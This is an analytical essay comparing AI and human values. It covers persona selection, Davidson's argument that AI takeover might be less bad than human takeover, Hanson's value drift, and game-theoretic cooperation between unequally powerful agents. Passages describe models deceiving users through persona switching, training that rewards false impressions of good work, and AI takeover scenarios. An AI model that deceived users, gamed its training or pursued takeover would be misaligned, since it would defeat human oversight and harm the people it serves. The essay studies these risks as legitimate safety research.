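A novelist can write a convincing murderer without wanting to kill anyone. A language model could likewise predict what a kind person would say without caring about others. Persona selection avoids part of this difficulty by attributing the goals to the character. If the Assistant is kind and its character determines what the system does, it may not matter whether anything else in the network is kind. But it is unclear whether something other than the character could also steer the system.

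Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant only as a disguise. Researchers often picture such a network as a shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction, wearing a mask. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant but has no goals of its own.

In between, the network might contain a simple mechanism for choosing among characters. For example, suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to answer questions well but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate a dishonest Alice, or it could answer as Alice most of the time and switch to Bob when someone asks about the Olympics. In the second case, neither character lies, because Bob doesn't know the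 answer and Alice never gets the question. The system as a whole still deceives its users, and examining either character's motives wouldn't reveal the deception.

Marks and colleagues do not think the evidence settles which picture is correct. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as though it were part of a computer file. A network with strong goals of its own might have done something more purposeful. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete a user's message about a coin toss. Heads meant a question about dice, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water supply. The model made the coin land heads 88% of the time and tails 1%. Across 50 variants of this test it tended to favour the task it preferred, while the version from before post-training usually gave each side about an even chance. The Assistant's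 preferences were therefore affecting text written in the user's voice. This might mean that the network itself has acquired those preferences, or that the Assistant's traits carry over into whatever the model writes.

This case could weaken as post-training grows. Networks that start with random weights can learn superhuman chess and Go through trial and error, without imitating human games, so whatever goals they pursue cannot come from human characters. Marks and colleagues expect that greatly increasing this kind of training for language models would give non-human goals more opportunity to develop. Developers increased post-training substantially in 2025, and the researchers' informal impression is that their model of assistant behavior did not become any less useful for prediction. They consider it plausible that it will become much less useful.

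### What evolution and developers reward

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) that the origin of human values may also have made them worse than they needed to be. Selfishness helped our ancestors survive and reproduce whenever they could get away with it, and cruelty often did too. People still gain from selfish behaviour because others cannot read their thoughts or watch them all the time. Developers can monitor a model far more closely and choose which behaviour to reward.

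Davidson thinks this is why current models are nicer, more patient and more honest than people. Direct measurements can test whether they are. He expects AI systems to meet human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would, so they would differ from people in ways that people approve of. His argument therefore does not depend on AI values being close to the human average. He notes that the standards in question are largely those of the liberal West.

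The argument depends on what developers actually reward. Davidson says that training rewards models for *appearing* nice and helpful. This leaves room for trainers to reward systems for creating a false impression of good work, which Jenner and Treutlein say might happen increasingly as systems become more capable. Davidson also expects a growing share of training to happen in automated environments, where a model is rewarded for completing a task such as writing software. This could give models a drive to make progress every minute, or an aversion to running out of time. A very powerful system that acted on these drives might fill the future with things that people do not value, even though the drives are not cruel.

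### Averages and tails

An AI system that seizes power is unlikely to be typical of AI systems, just as a dictator is unlikely to be typical of people. Forethought's note illustrates this with a graph of two bell curves, one for humans and one for AI, on a scale from evil to saintly. The AI curve has a better average but is much wider, because we know less about what future systems will value. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that the average person's moral score is 50, that scores have no upper or lower limit, and that anyone below 20 would seize power given the chance.

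| Group | Mean | Standard deviation | Share below 20 | Mean score of those below 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 10 | 0.13% (1 in 740) | 17 |
| AI systems | 60 | 25 | 5.5% (1 in 18) | 9 |

To find the share below a threshold t, we first work out how many standard deviations it lies from the mean:

z = (t − mean) / standard deviation

For people, z is (20 − 50)/10, or −3. For AI systems, it is (20 − 60)/25, or −1.6, so the threshold is much less extreme for them even though their average is higher. An AI system in this example is about 40 times as likely as a person to fall below the threshold, and the AI systems below it are worse on average than the people below it.

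The width of the AI curve matters more than its average. If the AI systems had the same standard deviation as people, only about 1 in 32,000 would fall below 20. Pope's argument and the persona selection model could both be reasons to expect a narrower curve. But the width of Davidson's curve represents our uncertainty about AI values, not the spread among the systems. Every system could have nearly the same values while we remain very unsure what those values are. In that case, a 5.5% share below 20 would mean a 5.5% chance that nearly all of them fall below 20.

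A bell curve may also understate how dangerous people are. Davidson suspects that the human curve has a long tail on the bad side, because the people most willing to seize power are likely to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous. If one person in a hundred belonged to a separate group with an average score of 15 and the same standard deviation, the share of people below 20 would be about six times as large. He also thinks AI systems are less likely than people to act out of sadism or revenge. But a ruler who already had everything would have fewer practical reasons to mistreat anyone.

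Davidson does not think a single moral score determines who seizes power. An agent with admirable long-term goals might take over to achieve them, while one with worse goals might refrain out of respect for the law or a willingness to accept correction. An AI takeover would therefore be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the system cooperative, but only moderate evidence that its other values were bad. He leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, though the note describes its methods and conclusions as tentative.

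He reaches that judgment partly because he doubts that AI systems will care about anything truly alien. He thinks the world divides naturally into concepts that both people and machines learn, so an AI system's goals should at least be recognizable. He also considers whether a system's values could become strange as its understanding of the world changes. He notes that people a thousand years ago might have said that only God was good, a view that did not survive scientific and intellectual progress. But he thinks this worry about AI is overstated, because human values would probably keep changing too if people stayed in control.

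## The case that human values are no more fixed than AI values

Most comparisons of AI values with human ones use people alive now. The economist Robin Hanson, who worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, thinks this makes the human range look narrower than it is. He argues that values have changed greatly over history and will keep changing, so people in the distant future may be as strange to us as any AI system. If he is right, it is unclear why we should fear divergence more when it comes from machines.

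### Hanson's argument from history

In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), Hanson writes that even ignoring AI, "our default future was never going to be aligned", meaning that it wouldn't do what people today would want. He assumes that anthropologists have shown that "humans are very culturally plastic", that cultures have changed greatly over the last 100,000 years at roughly the same rate as technology and the economy, and that this rate will probably increase more than fiftyfold within about a century. If so, our descendants will soon have very different values, perhaps while we are still alive and less powerful than they are. In a 2012 comment on a paper about superhuman AI, Hanson had warned that faster change gives older people more reason to dislike the values of the generation replacing them.

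In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases conversations in which Hanson put numbers on this acceleration. Twenty thousand years ago, the economy took about 250,000 years to double. A few centuries ago it took about 1,000 years, and now it takes about 15. If values kept exact pace with growth, 15 years of modern life would change them as much as 1,000 years of farming once did.

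Hanson thinks argument and reflection have had little to do with these changes. In Lantz's paraphrase, cultures whose practices succeed persist, grow and get copied, and what succeeds depends on the circumstances. Foragers who took up farming acquired values that suited farming. As people have become richer, they have partly gone back to foragers' values, so they accept hierarchy and obedience at work but prefer democracy, travel and art in their own time. Hanson also lists ways we might appal an ancient visitor, such as by abandoning their gods, talking back to authority and putting romance before duty to family.

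If values follow circumstances, they are less arbitrary than the amount of change suggests. Hanson is most confident in predicting that our descendants will be adapted to their conditions, and he dismisses a future full of paperclips because he can't imagine an environment that would favour it. Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, doubts that changing values drove long-run history. People became less egalitarian and keener on slavery mostly after they took up farming, and those attitudes were not why they took it up.

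History can show that typical human values have changed a great deal, and that people alive today are a poor sample of everyone who has held a moral code. But every value a past society held is part of the human range, so these changes don't show that people could come to value just anything.

### AI systems as descendants

Hanson's comparison also depends on AI systems being closer to us than pessimists expect. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), a Quillette essay, he argues that culture has shaped human behaviour more than DNA has for at least ten thousand years. Developers are now passing on that culture, including friendship, music, law and a liking for jokes, to AI systems. He therefore considers these systems our descendants, and says that fighting one's descendants because they are strange is "a huge evolutionary mistake". He compares such a fight to forbidding anyone to leave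 Earth in case people in space eventually outnumber those who stayed.

He means "descendant" literally. *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* applies the word to anything that inherits a tendency and can pass it on, including a novel that inspires similar novels and, trivially, pebbles that a kicked pebble sets rolling. One commenter replied that broadening the definition doesn't broaden what people care about, since they care about their children for reasons that have nothing to do with Darwinian theory. The comparison with space has a similar weakness, because emigrants would still have human brains, and the dispute is about whether AI systems inherit enough without one.

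Hanson accuses people who worry about AI of "othering" it, or treating it as a hostile outsider simply because it is different. In *Does AI Risk "Other" the AIs?* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith agrees that people have often mistaken difference for danger, but notes that some differences justify fear, such as a neighbour's willingness to commit murder. He finds Hanson's optimism under-argued because training a system to fit into the human economy does not guarantee that it will have humanlike values, and laws that restrain it now may not do so once AI systems hold most of the power.

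Hanson argues that pessimists' reasoning about AI would also condemn our human descendants. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that we can predict little about what a mind will want later from how it was trained, just as no one could have predicted from natural selection that humans would like ice cream. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), Hanson says such arguments "prove way too much", because selection and training will change future people too. He adds that "human culture makes us quite pliable", in reply to those who think people are less pliable than AI systems.

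He also suspects that later wants can be predicted at least partly from training. Falk Lieder, replying to a repost of Hanson's essay, argues that the taste for ice cream was predictable because evolution gave us crude detectors for nourishing food, and a new food with the right few features was bound to set them off. Erich Grunewald answers that this reasoning works for ice cream but would hardly have let anyone predict poetry, chess or monasteries.

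A commenter on Hanson's original post compared unguided change to random changes to an engine's blueprint. Most would stop the engine from running, though a good engineer could still improve it. Cultural change is less random, because a society that cannot feed itself or raise children will not last. But this selection keeps whatever spreads, which may not be what anyone now values.

### Four decades of surveys

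Surveys record changes in values directly, but only over a short period. In *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), Jackson and Medvedev analysed answers that 406,185 people in 76 national cultures gave to the World Values Survey between 1981 and 2022. For each of 40 questions that appeared in all seven waves, they measured how widely the national averages varied.

Country averages moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions. Variation between countries grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% on prostitution, 61% on euthanasia and 42% on the importance of obedience in children. Divorce, suicide and abortion also showed some of the largest increases. On these seven questions, people in Europe, the Americas and Oceania gave steadily more weight to individual freedom, while averages in Asia and Africa stayed about the same. Some countries moved in opposite directions. The share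 of Australians who called obedience an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18%, while among Pakistanis it rose from 32% to 49%.

Neighbouring countries became more alike in their overall pattern of answers. The link between geographic closeness and similar values strengthened from 0.16 in the first wave to 0.35 in the seventh. Countries with similar religions also tended to have similar values, even after allowing for wealth and location.

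Places that grow richer at similar rates can change their values by different amounts. Income per person roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and about 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them widened by half. This is evidence against any simple version of Hanson's assumption that values change as fast as the economy does.

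Hanson's *World Value Drift* (2024) calls the results "mildly good news for value diversity and drift", since most of the world is not following the rich West. He still thinks there is too little variety, because selection among cultures requires different cultures. He also expects elites elsewhere to adopt Western values and others eventually to follow.

The survey covers 41 years, about 0.04% of the 100,000 that Hanson discusses, so it cannot settle a claim about millennia. Even within those years, Jackson and Medvedev found that divergence slowed in later waves. Among 33 countries with data for three successive decades, values were more distinctive in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but their distinctiveness did not change significantly after that. Someone who accepts Hanson's link between growth and values could reply that the economy now doubles nearly three times in 41 years, as many times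 as it did in 2,700 years of farming. But that reply assumes the link that the survey would have to confirm.

The study also measures the spread between nations at each date, whereas Hanson's claim is mainly about change over time. Most of the seven questions ask whether a kind of act is justifiable, so they are closer to norms than to basic values in Schwartz's sense. Two countries could disagree about divorce while caring equally about loyalty and children's welfare. Katja Grace similarly suggested to Hanson that core values such as happiness might have changed little while the means of pursuing them changed a lot. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson answered that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do.

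### Why small differences might matter

How much a difference in values matters depends partly on how much power someone has to act on their values. Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (2009) concerns minds powerful enough to shape the whole future. He argues that without "detailed reliable inheritance" from human morals, the future would contain almost nothing of worth. He illustrates this by removing one value at a time. A mind that never got bored might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever. Another might want only the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend, and produce that feeling without doing either. A third might make real discoveries in a universe where no one was conscious to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says that losing some other values would do less damage.

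In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), Carlsmith looks for a general argument behind such examples. The closest he finds is "extremal Goodhart", a version of the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. As in Jenner and Treutlein's objection to Grace, two ways of scoring outcomes agree about familiar options but disagree when a powerful optimizer searches far beyond them. Carlsmith does not think the argument is conclusive, because it still needs an explanation of when and why the agreement breaks down.

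The same reasoning applies to humans. Carlsmith has friends who would happily accept endless repeated bliss, or a life of ideal experiences in a simulator. If they would still think so after reflection, they are in effect "paperclippers" relative to Yudkowsky, meaning that their ideal future would be as worthless to him as one full of paperclips. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, have a lot in common with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. But given unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty.

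### Two neighbours and the universe

Population ethics, the study of how to value futures with different numbers of people, provides a case that we can work through. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, point out that its rival theories have radically different ideal futures. Suppose that N people each have welfare w, where 0 means a life barely worth living. Maya values the total. Her neighbour Tom thinks an extra life improves the world only if its welfare is above 2:

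Maya's score = N × w

Tom's score = N × (w − 2)

| Outcome | People | Welfare each | Maya's score | Tom's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town builds a clinic | 1,000 | 7 | 7,000 | 5,000 |
| Town builds a park | 1,000 | 6.5 | 6,500 | 4,500 |
| Crowded universe | 100 trillion | 1 | 100 trillion | −100 trillion |
| Spacious universe | 1 trillion | 10 | 10 trillion | 8 trillion |

They both prefer the clinic by the same margin. Whenever a choice leaves the number of people unchanged, Tom's score is Maya's minus a constant, so they rank the options identically. They could vote the same way for forty years and never discover that they disagree. But if Maya controlled the universe, she would choose the crowded one, which Tom considers far worse than having no people at all. Tom would choose the spacious one, which Maya would consider a loss of nine-tenths of what was possible.

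The disaster also requires one of them to have complete control. If each could block the other, they might settle for 10 trillion people with a welfare of 2.5, which scores 25 trillion for Maya and 5 trillion for Tom. Carlsmith likewise suggests that the alignment problem is partly about the balance of power. People have never shared a single set of values, and laws, incentives and checks on one another help them live together. A commenter on his essay adds that if every powerful newcomer with different values made us worse off, ordinary population growth would too, which seems wrong.

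Carlsmith warns that many AI systems with different values might check one another and still leave nothing for people. A universe shared by AI systems making staples and thumbtacks, for example, would be little better than one full of paperclips. If AI systems held nearly all the power, humans might have nothing to bargain with.

Taken to its limit, the argument implies that none of us should trust anyone else with the future, or even ourselves after reading a persuasive book. Carlsmith does not accept that conclusion. He thinks a great many people would create a future much better than one full of paperclips. If so, that could be a clue that value fragility is overstated for some AI systems too. In later work he notes that some values are not fragile at all. Someone who wants at least one paperclip, for example, will be content with almost any future that contains one.

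He also suggests that a little concern for what others want might prevent the worst results. The amount needed depends on the case. Maya would have to give Tom's score about 71% as much weight as her own before she preferred the compromise to the crowded universe.

Hitting a narrow target can still be likely. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. People who wanted a good future might find one in the same way. The analogy helps less if people want different things, unless reflection would lead them to agree. Carlsmith describes the assumption that reflection would do this as convenient and so far undefended.

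### Would the past have approved?

Hanson's case would be weaker if people from the past would accept our values once they understood them, because the change would then look more like learning than drift. Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the ancient Greeks would remain after reflection. Aristotle defended slavery, but perhaps we could have persuaded him that he was wrong. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz replied to Hanson in a similar way. In Lantz's paraphrase, he expects that an average ancient Greek would recover from the initial shock and endorse most of our attitudes, and would be fine with giving up the worship of Apollo after realizing there was no longer any practical reason for it.

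No one can run this test, and each side can choose its examples. The end of slavery makes moral change look like progress, but a Roman father might not see the decline of family duty that way. It also matters whose approval we ask for. We are glad the Greeks didn't force their values on us, but Carlsmith points out that nearly any beings would be glad to have the values they ended up with, including beings who wanted to maximize suffering. He thinks we should ask whether the Greeks, after reflection, would be glad that they didn't.

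Garfinkel's main objection to Hanson is that human biology creates at least very strong biases towards certain values, which AI systems need not share. The genetic argument for a common human brain design supports him, since that design could stay much the same through 100,000 years of cultural change. Hanson answers that culture already lets people hold a very wide range of values, with no obvious limit, and that genetic engineering could widen the range. He accepts that AI could in principle have any values, but expects its values to stay close to human ones for a while because AI will take over jobs and social roles that people have held.

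That answer supports a prediction about the near future better than it supports the claim that human values are no more fixed than AI values. Genetic engineering might eventually remove the biological limits on people, but AI systems start without them. Hanson's historical evidence also comes entirely from people who had those limits.

Even if human values drifted as far as AI values might, that would be no reason to worry less about AI. Carlsmith argues that if future people would otherwise create a world that we would find worthless even after reflection, anyone who cares about the future has a reason to try to influence those people's values as well as those of AIs. He feels uneasy about that kind of control and thinks Hanson is right to raise the problem. The two cases also differ in their immediate danger. People usually survive when their grandchildren develop strange values, but Hanson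 concedes that a single AI system that suddenly took over would be less likely than a whole changing society to respect the property of "obsolete humans".

Hanson now treats drift in human culture as a problem to fix. In *The End of Culture* (2026), he proposes replacing accidental cultural change with "deliberate steering" by more competent forms of government. He would steer towards cultures that can survive and spread, whereas Yudkowsky wants to preserve what people care about. Hanson expects that most people would have to change their values before agreeing to his plan.

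## The case that social life pushes any agent towards similar values

Hanson thinks cultures keep whatever practices succeed. If so, problems that never go away should produce similar rules everywhere. People in every society have relatives who need help, neighbours who might cheat them and possessions that others want. On this view, moral codes resemble one another because they address the same problems, so human values are less arbitrary than moral disagreement suggests. The argument might also apply to AI systems, since two machines that share a world could face some of these problems even without human brains.

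### Seven problems of cooperation

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) call their version of this idea morality-as-cooperation. It draws on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In some games both sides can gain, but often only if they coordinate or stop each other from cheating. Curry and colleagues define morality as the collection of instincts, rules and institutions that solve these problems. They identify seven types of problem, so they expect people everywhere to praise seven kinds of conduct. The table also gives the share of 60 societies in which they found evidence of praise for each.

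| Problem | Conduct that solves it | Societies |
|---|---|---|
| Helping genetic relatives | Family duty | 78% |
| Coordinating for mutual benefit | Loyalty to the group | 73% |
| Trading favours without being cheated | Reciprocity, including revenge | 72% |
| Settling a contest by showing strength | Bravery | 53% |
| Settling a contest by giving way | Respect for superiors | 58% |
| Dividing something that both sides want | Fairness | 15% |
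| Deciding who keeps something | Respect for property | 90% |

Bravery and respect are the least obvious entries on the list. When two rivals want the same thing, both avoid injury if each shows its strength and the weaker one backs down. Curry and colleagues think this is why people admire both warriors and obedient sons.

The theory does not require a human brain. Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, compare moral rules to eating utensils, which come in many forms but do the same job. Inborn feelings, customs, institutions and technologies can all make people cooperate. But different species face different cooperation problems, as Darwin's hive-bees illustrate, and an AI system would not face all seven of ours. Family duty comes from genes that spread by helping copies of themselves in relatives, and an AI system has no genes. The problems of coordination, exchange and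 possession look more general, because they could arise between almost any agents that want things and can affect one another.

### The ethnographic evidence

To test whether people everywhere approve of the seven kinds of conduct, Curry and colleagues used the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of researchers' descriptions of societies. They randomly sampled 60 societies from six regions, which reduced the risk of counting one moral tradition several times when neighbours had borrowed it from each other. The archive held at least 1,200 pages on each society, and at least one trained ethnographer who knew the language had lived there for more than a year.

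They collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms. Two of the researchers read them all and recorded whether each presented any of the seven kinds of conduct as morally good or bad. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs the first two found relevant, and the three discussed their differences until they agreed.

Of the 962 moral evaluations counted, 961 were positive. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid of anyone. Seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk, however, showed that they approved of respecting property. John Locke wrote in 1690 that almost every moral principle was condemned by some whole society, and the study is good evidence that he was wrong about these seven principles.

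But the 99.9% figure makes the evidence sound stronger than it is. The coders counted a mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. The theory also allows people to condemn cooperation that gets in the way of some larger cooperation, as when thieves loyally help one another rob a bank, so counterexamples are easy to explain away. On average, the coders found only 4.4 of the seven values in each society. Curry and colleagues attribute much of this to gaps in the record, since they found more of the values in societies whose records had more paragraphs. *Gods are watching and so what?* warns that missing data and unrepresentative samples are common problems in this kind of research.

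Fairness was rare partly because the researchers counted only cases where dividing something settled or prevented a dispute. The third coder at first included ordinary sharing, so initial agreement about fairness was only 0.14, on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

Alfano and colleagues extended the work to 256 societies. They listed words and phrases for each value, such as "give-and-take" and "kept her promise" for reciprocity, and used a computer to count them in 9,653 paragraphs about ethics. The frequencies differed only slightly between regions and between ways of life such as herding and farming.

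But counting words doesn't distinguish praise from blame, so "helping your family is good" and "helping your family is bad" get the same score. The results also matched the earlier hand coding poorly. For family duty, the method flagged 579 paragraphs from the original 60 societies, and human coders had marked only 110 of those. It predicted fairness in 58% of these societies, while the human coders found it in 15%. The larger study therefore shows that ethnographers wrote about these subjects nearly everywhere, but adds little evidence that people everywhere approve of the conduct.

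Alfano and colleagues also read some of the paragraphs and found apparent counterexamples. One ethnographer wrote that the !Kung of southern Africa attach no value to fighting and treat healers as heroes. That doesn't mean they condemn courage, which a healer or hunter may also need. One ethnographer of the Navajo reported that every favour creates a debt, while another reported that nobody has to return help. At least one of them must have been wrong or have generalized too far, and the same could be true of other entries in the archive.

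Praise for cooperation also doesn't show that morality is only about cooperation. In a comment printed with Curry's study, the psychologist Paul Bloom points out that people everywhere also have moral views about sex and the treatment of the dead. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* objects that the theory neglects disgust. Two other commentators, Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, say people in India have kept the prohibition on killing cows even when it meant starving. Curry and colleagues answer that Hindus call the cow their mother, so the rule may extend family duty, and that rules about corpses may protect others from disease. They accept that the theory may not explain every moral rule. If some rules have nothing to do with cooperation, the argument from shared problems gives no reason to expect other agents to have them.

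### Ranking and outsiders

Two societies can praise all seven kinds of conduct and still rank them differently. Curry and colleagues could record only whether a value was present, not how strongly people held it. They had the impression that some societies put family above the group while others did the reverse, and that the duty of revenge was overwhelming in some places but gave way to group harmony in others. The philosopher David Wong gives a Chinese example in another of the comments. Confucius said that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, but the later Confucian Xunzi said that a son should follow what is right rather than his father. Both valued family and justice, but they would have given opposite advice.

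People can agree that fairness matters most and still disagree about what it requires. In an experiment that Smith and Kurzban describe, one player did three times as much work as the other to earn a sum of money. The player who did more work thought it fairer to divide the money according to work, while the other thought an equal split was fairer.

The study also shows little about how people treat outsiders. Its coding instructions describe respect for property as not stealing "from your group at least", and its examples of group loyalty include favouring members and going to war for them. A society that punished theft from neighbours and celebrated raids on strangers would have counted as respecting property. Alfano and colleagues found such cases, including the Bedouin, among whom stealing an enemy's cattle was "not robbery but an exploit to be proud of".

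An AI system could likewise approve of everything on the list but value deference far more than the rest, or keep its promises only to other AI systems. Whether it would cooperate with people depends partly on what they could offer it or do to it.

### When threats stop working

Game theorists often study this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets R = 3. If both defect, each gets P = 1. If only one defects, the defector gets T = 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 each, when cooperating would have given them 3 each.

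Repetition can change this. Suppose that each player threatens to defect for ever if the other defects even once. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of a point in the next round. It lies between 0 and 1, and is lower for players who are impatient or expect the relationship to end soon. The value of cooperating for ever is:

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

A player who defects gets T once and P in every later round:

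T + δP / (1 − δ)

Cooperation pays if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to:

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With these payoffs the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. Two players who care only about themselves can therefore cooperate indefinitely if each values the next round at least half as much as this one.

Now suppose one player grows stronger and suffers less when cooperation breaks down, while the weaker player's payoffs stay the same. The table shows the stronger player's choices, with totals for a discount factor of 0.9.

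| Stronger player's P | Threshold for δ | Total from cooperating | Total from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 30 | 14 |
| 2.5 | 0.8 | 30 | 27.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 30 | 32 |

When P reaches 3, the stronger player does as well after cooperation breaks down as it did by cooperating, and it also keeps the gain from the first betrayal. The threshold is then 1, which no player who discounts the future at all can meet, so the threat of a breakdown no longer deters betrayal.

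A discount factor above the threshold doesn't guarantee cooperation either. If both players expect the other always to defect, neither gains by stopping first. Outsiders can make cooperation easier, though, by refusing to deal with anyone who cheats. A strong player then has more to lose, and its P falls again.

David Hume described the extreme case in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751): rational creatures living among us who were so weak that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thought the laws of humanity would require us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us and they could have no property. He thought this was our actual relationship with animals. He added that Europeans' great superiority over Indians had tempted them to imagine the same relationship there, and to throw off all restraints of justice.

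Morality-as-cooperation also ties fairness to bargaining power. Curry and colleagues explain fairness as a way to settle a dispute in line with each side's power, and expect equal shares when the two sides are equally powerful. Suppose two parties have 10 units to divide and neither gets anything without a deal. A standard bargaining solution gives each of them 5. If one party could get 8 without a deal, the same solution gives it those 8 plus half of the remaining 2, so it gets 9 and the other gets 1.

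An AI system that needs people to run its power stations and repair its hardware has a low P. If it could do those jobs itself, its P would be much higher, and people would be closer to the position of Hume's creatures. Social life would then put much less pressure on it to cooperate with us, even if it still had good reasons to cooperate with other AI systems.

### Do moral codes converge on the truth?

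People have sometimes extended protection to those who could do little to threaten them, so bargaining power cannot fully explain moral change. The philosopher Michael Huemer offers a more ambitious explanation in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016). He argues that societies are becoming more liberal because liberalism is correct. By liberalism he means treating people as moral equals, respecting individual dignity, and opposing gratuitous violence and coercion. Huemer is a moral realist, meaning he thinks there are objective moral truths and that people can know some of them.

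Huemer cites the fall in Europe's murder rate from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. He also notes that over the past two centuries every country has outlawed slavery, and democracy has spread from no countries to about half of them. He thinks these changes are too consistent to be accidental, because they have gone in the same direction for a long time, in nearly every part of the world, and they fit a single moral outlook.

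He compares this to the history of science. The Iroquois once believed that a muskrat had made the continents by piling mud on a turtle's back, and other peoples had other stories, but geologists everywhere now accept plate tectonics. So early disagreement about morality is not evidence that there is nothing to discover. The comparison challenges the contrast between science and morality that makes values look arbitrary.

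On his account, moral progress doesn't require anyone to see the whole truth. A few people are slightly less biased than their contemporaries and notice some of their society's errors. They tend to argue well and have influential jobs, so others gradually follow, and the next generation of reformers can start from there. Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but could not accept extending this to atheists, as later reformers did.

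Huemer thinks that people discover moral truths with the same general capacity for reasoning that they use in mathematics. If he is right, AI systems might reach the same moral conclusions as people. But his explanation of why slavery ended also assumes that people tend to abolish practices they regard as seriously unjust, and an AI system might not share that motivation.

### The debunking reply

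Evolutionary debunking arguments challenge the idea that our moral beliefs track such truths. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, explain the reasoning with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that someone gave you a pill to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have any justification for it. Natural selection may have worked like the pill, since it favoured attitudes that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those attitudes were correct. The philosopher Sharon Street concludes that our values are extremely unlikely to match moral truths that exist independently of us.

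Huemer answers that evolution cannot explain the liberal trend. If liberal values helped people reproduce, they should have appeared long before recorded history, and if they did not, natural selection does not explain why they spread. Nor could evolution explain the trend if these values became useful only recently, because the change was much too fast to be genetic. No gene for racism disappeared from the American population in the 1960s. He does accept that evolution can debunk older attitudes, such as approval of killing others for their land.

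The philosopher Nathan Cofnas accepts much of this but thinks the trend has another cause. In *A debunking explanation for moral progress* (2019), he argues that most people have always disliked being bullied. Nomadic foragers banded together against would-be tyrants and shared meat with the whole group. Farming brought larger populations, armies and rulers who were harder to overthrow, so people took thousands of years to regain some of that equality. As life became safer, they also grew more sensitive to violence and found it easier to empathize with others. He argues that self-interest and empathy can both be explained without moral truth, since empathy evolved because it helped our ancestors care for relatives and exchange favours.

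Hopster's *Explaining historical moral convergence* (2019) adds that the changes influenced one another. Societies that trade, share technologies and remember the same world wars may come to share values, and people who reject one form of discrimination may see that consistency requires them to reject others. In *Testing Moral Progress*, Hanson argues that growing wealth explains the changes better than moral learning does, and questions whether values have converged at all. The recent divergence between countries in the World Values Survey partly supports his doubt.

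The treatment of outsiders fits Cofnas's explanation well. Foragers who were equals within their group often fought their neighbours without mercy, and in one survey of such societies, war caused between 8% and 59% of male deaths. Modern concern for foreigners is greater but still limited. The United States spends less than 1% of its federal budget on foreign aid, yet 57% of likely voters in a 2017 poll thought this was too much, and only 6% thought it too little. If people were coming to recognize that everyone is morally equal, it would be odd for them to treat fellow citizens as equals so much more readily than foreigners. Huemer can reply that reform proceeds in small steps and that this bias is already weakening. Cofnas himself says that convergence alone does not show which side is right.

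Huemer's explanation gives some hope that good reasoning would lead an AI system to recognize everyone's interests. But the pressures Cofnas describes work only if oppressed people can push back or those in power can feel for them. Reflection might even lead a system away from human values. Dale and Saad warn that an AI system could change its values after considering a debunking argument, whether or not the argument was sound.

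### Cooperating without caring

During the First World War, soldiers in opposing trenches often avoided killing each other. Cofnas takes this as evidence that people can empathize even with enemies. But each side could retaliate the next day, so, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, we would expect the same restraint from soldiers who felt nothing for one another. The threat of retaliation less easily explains why British, French and German soldiers left their trenches at Christmas in 1914 to sing carols together.

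A theory of cooperation mainly explains why agents behave cooperatively, which is different from valuing others for their own sake. Bloom notes that rats and dogs cooperate but presumably have no idea of right and wrong. Ruse imagines superbrains that cooperate with no sense of obligation. Curry and colleagues call moral rules strategies for cooperation "as opposed to altruism" and expect them to be self-serving in the end, by which they mean that the rules serve our genes. A mother whose love evolved because it helped her genes to spread can still love her child for the child's own sake. An AI system that came to cooperate by calculating its own advantage, however, might never acquire such a feeling.

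The difference shows when power becomes unequal. Suppose that the stronger player in the earlier game adds a fraction w of the weaker player's points to its own score. It gets 3 in each round after a breakdown, while the weaker player gets 1, and δ is still 0.9. The totals are now:

Cooperating: 30 + 30w

Defecting: 32 + 9w

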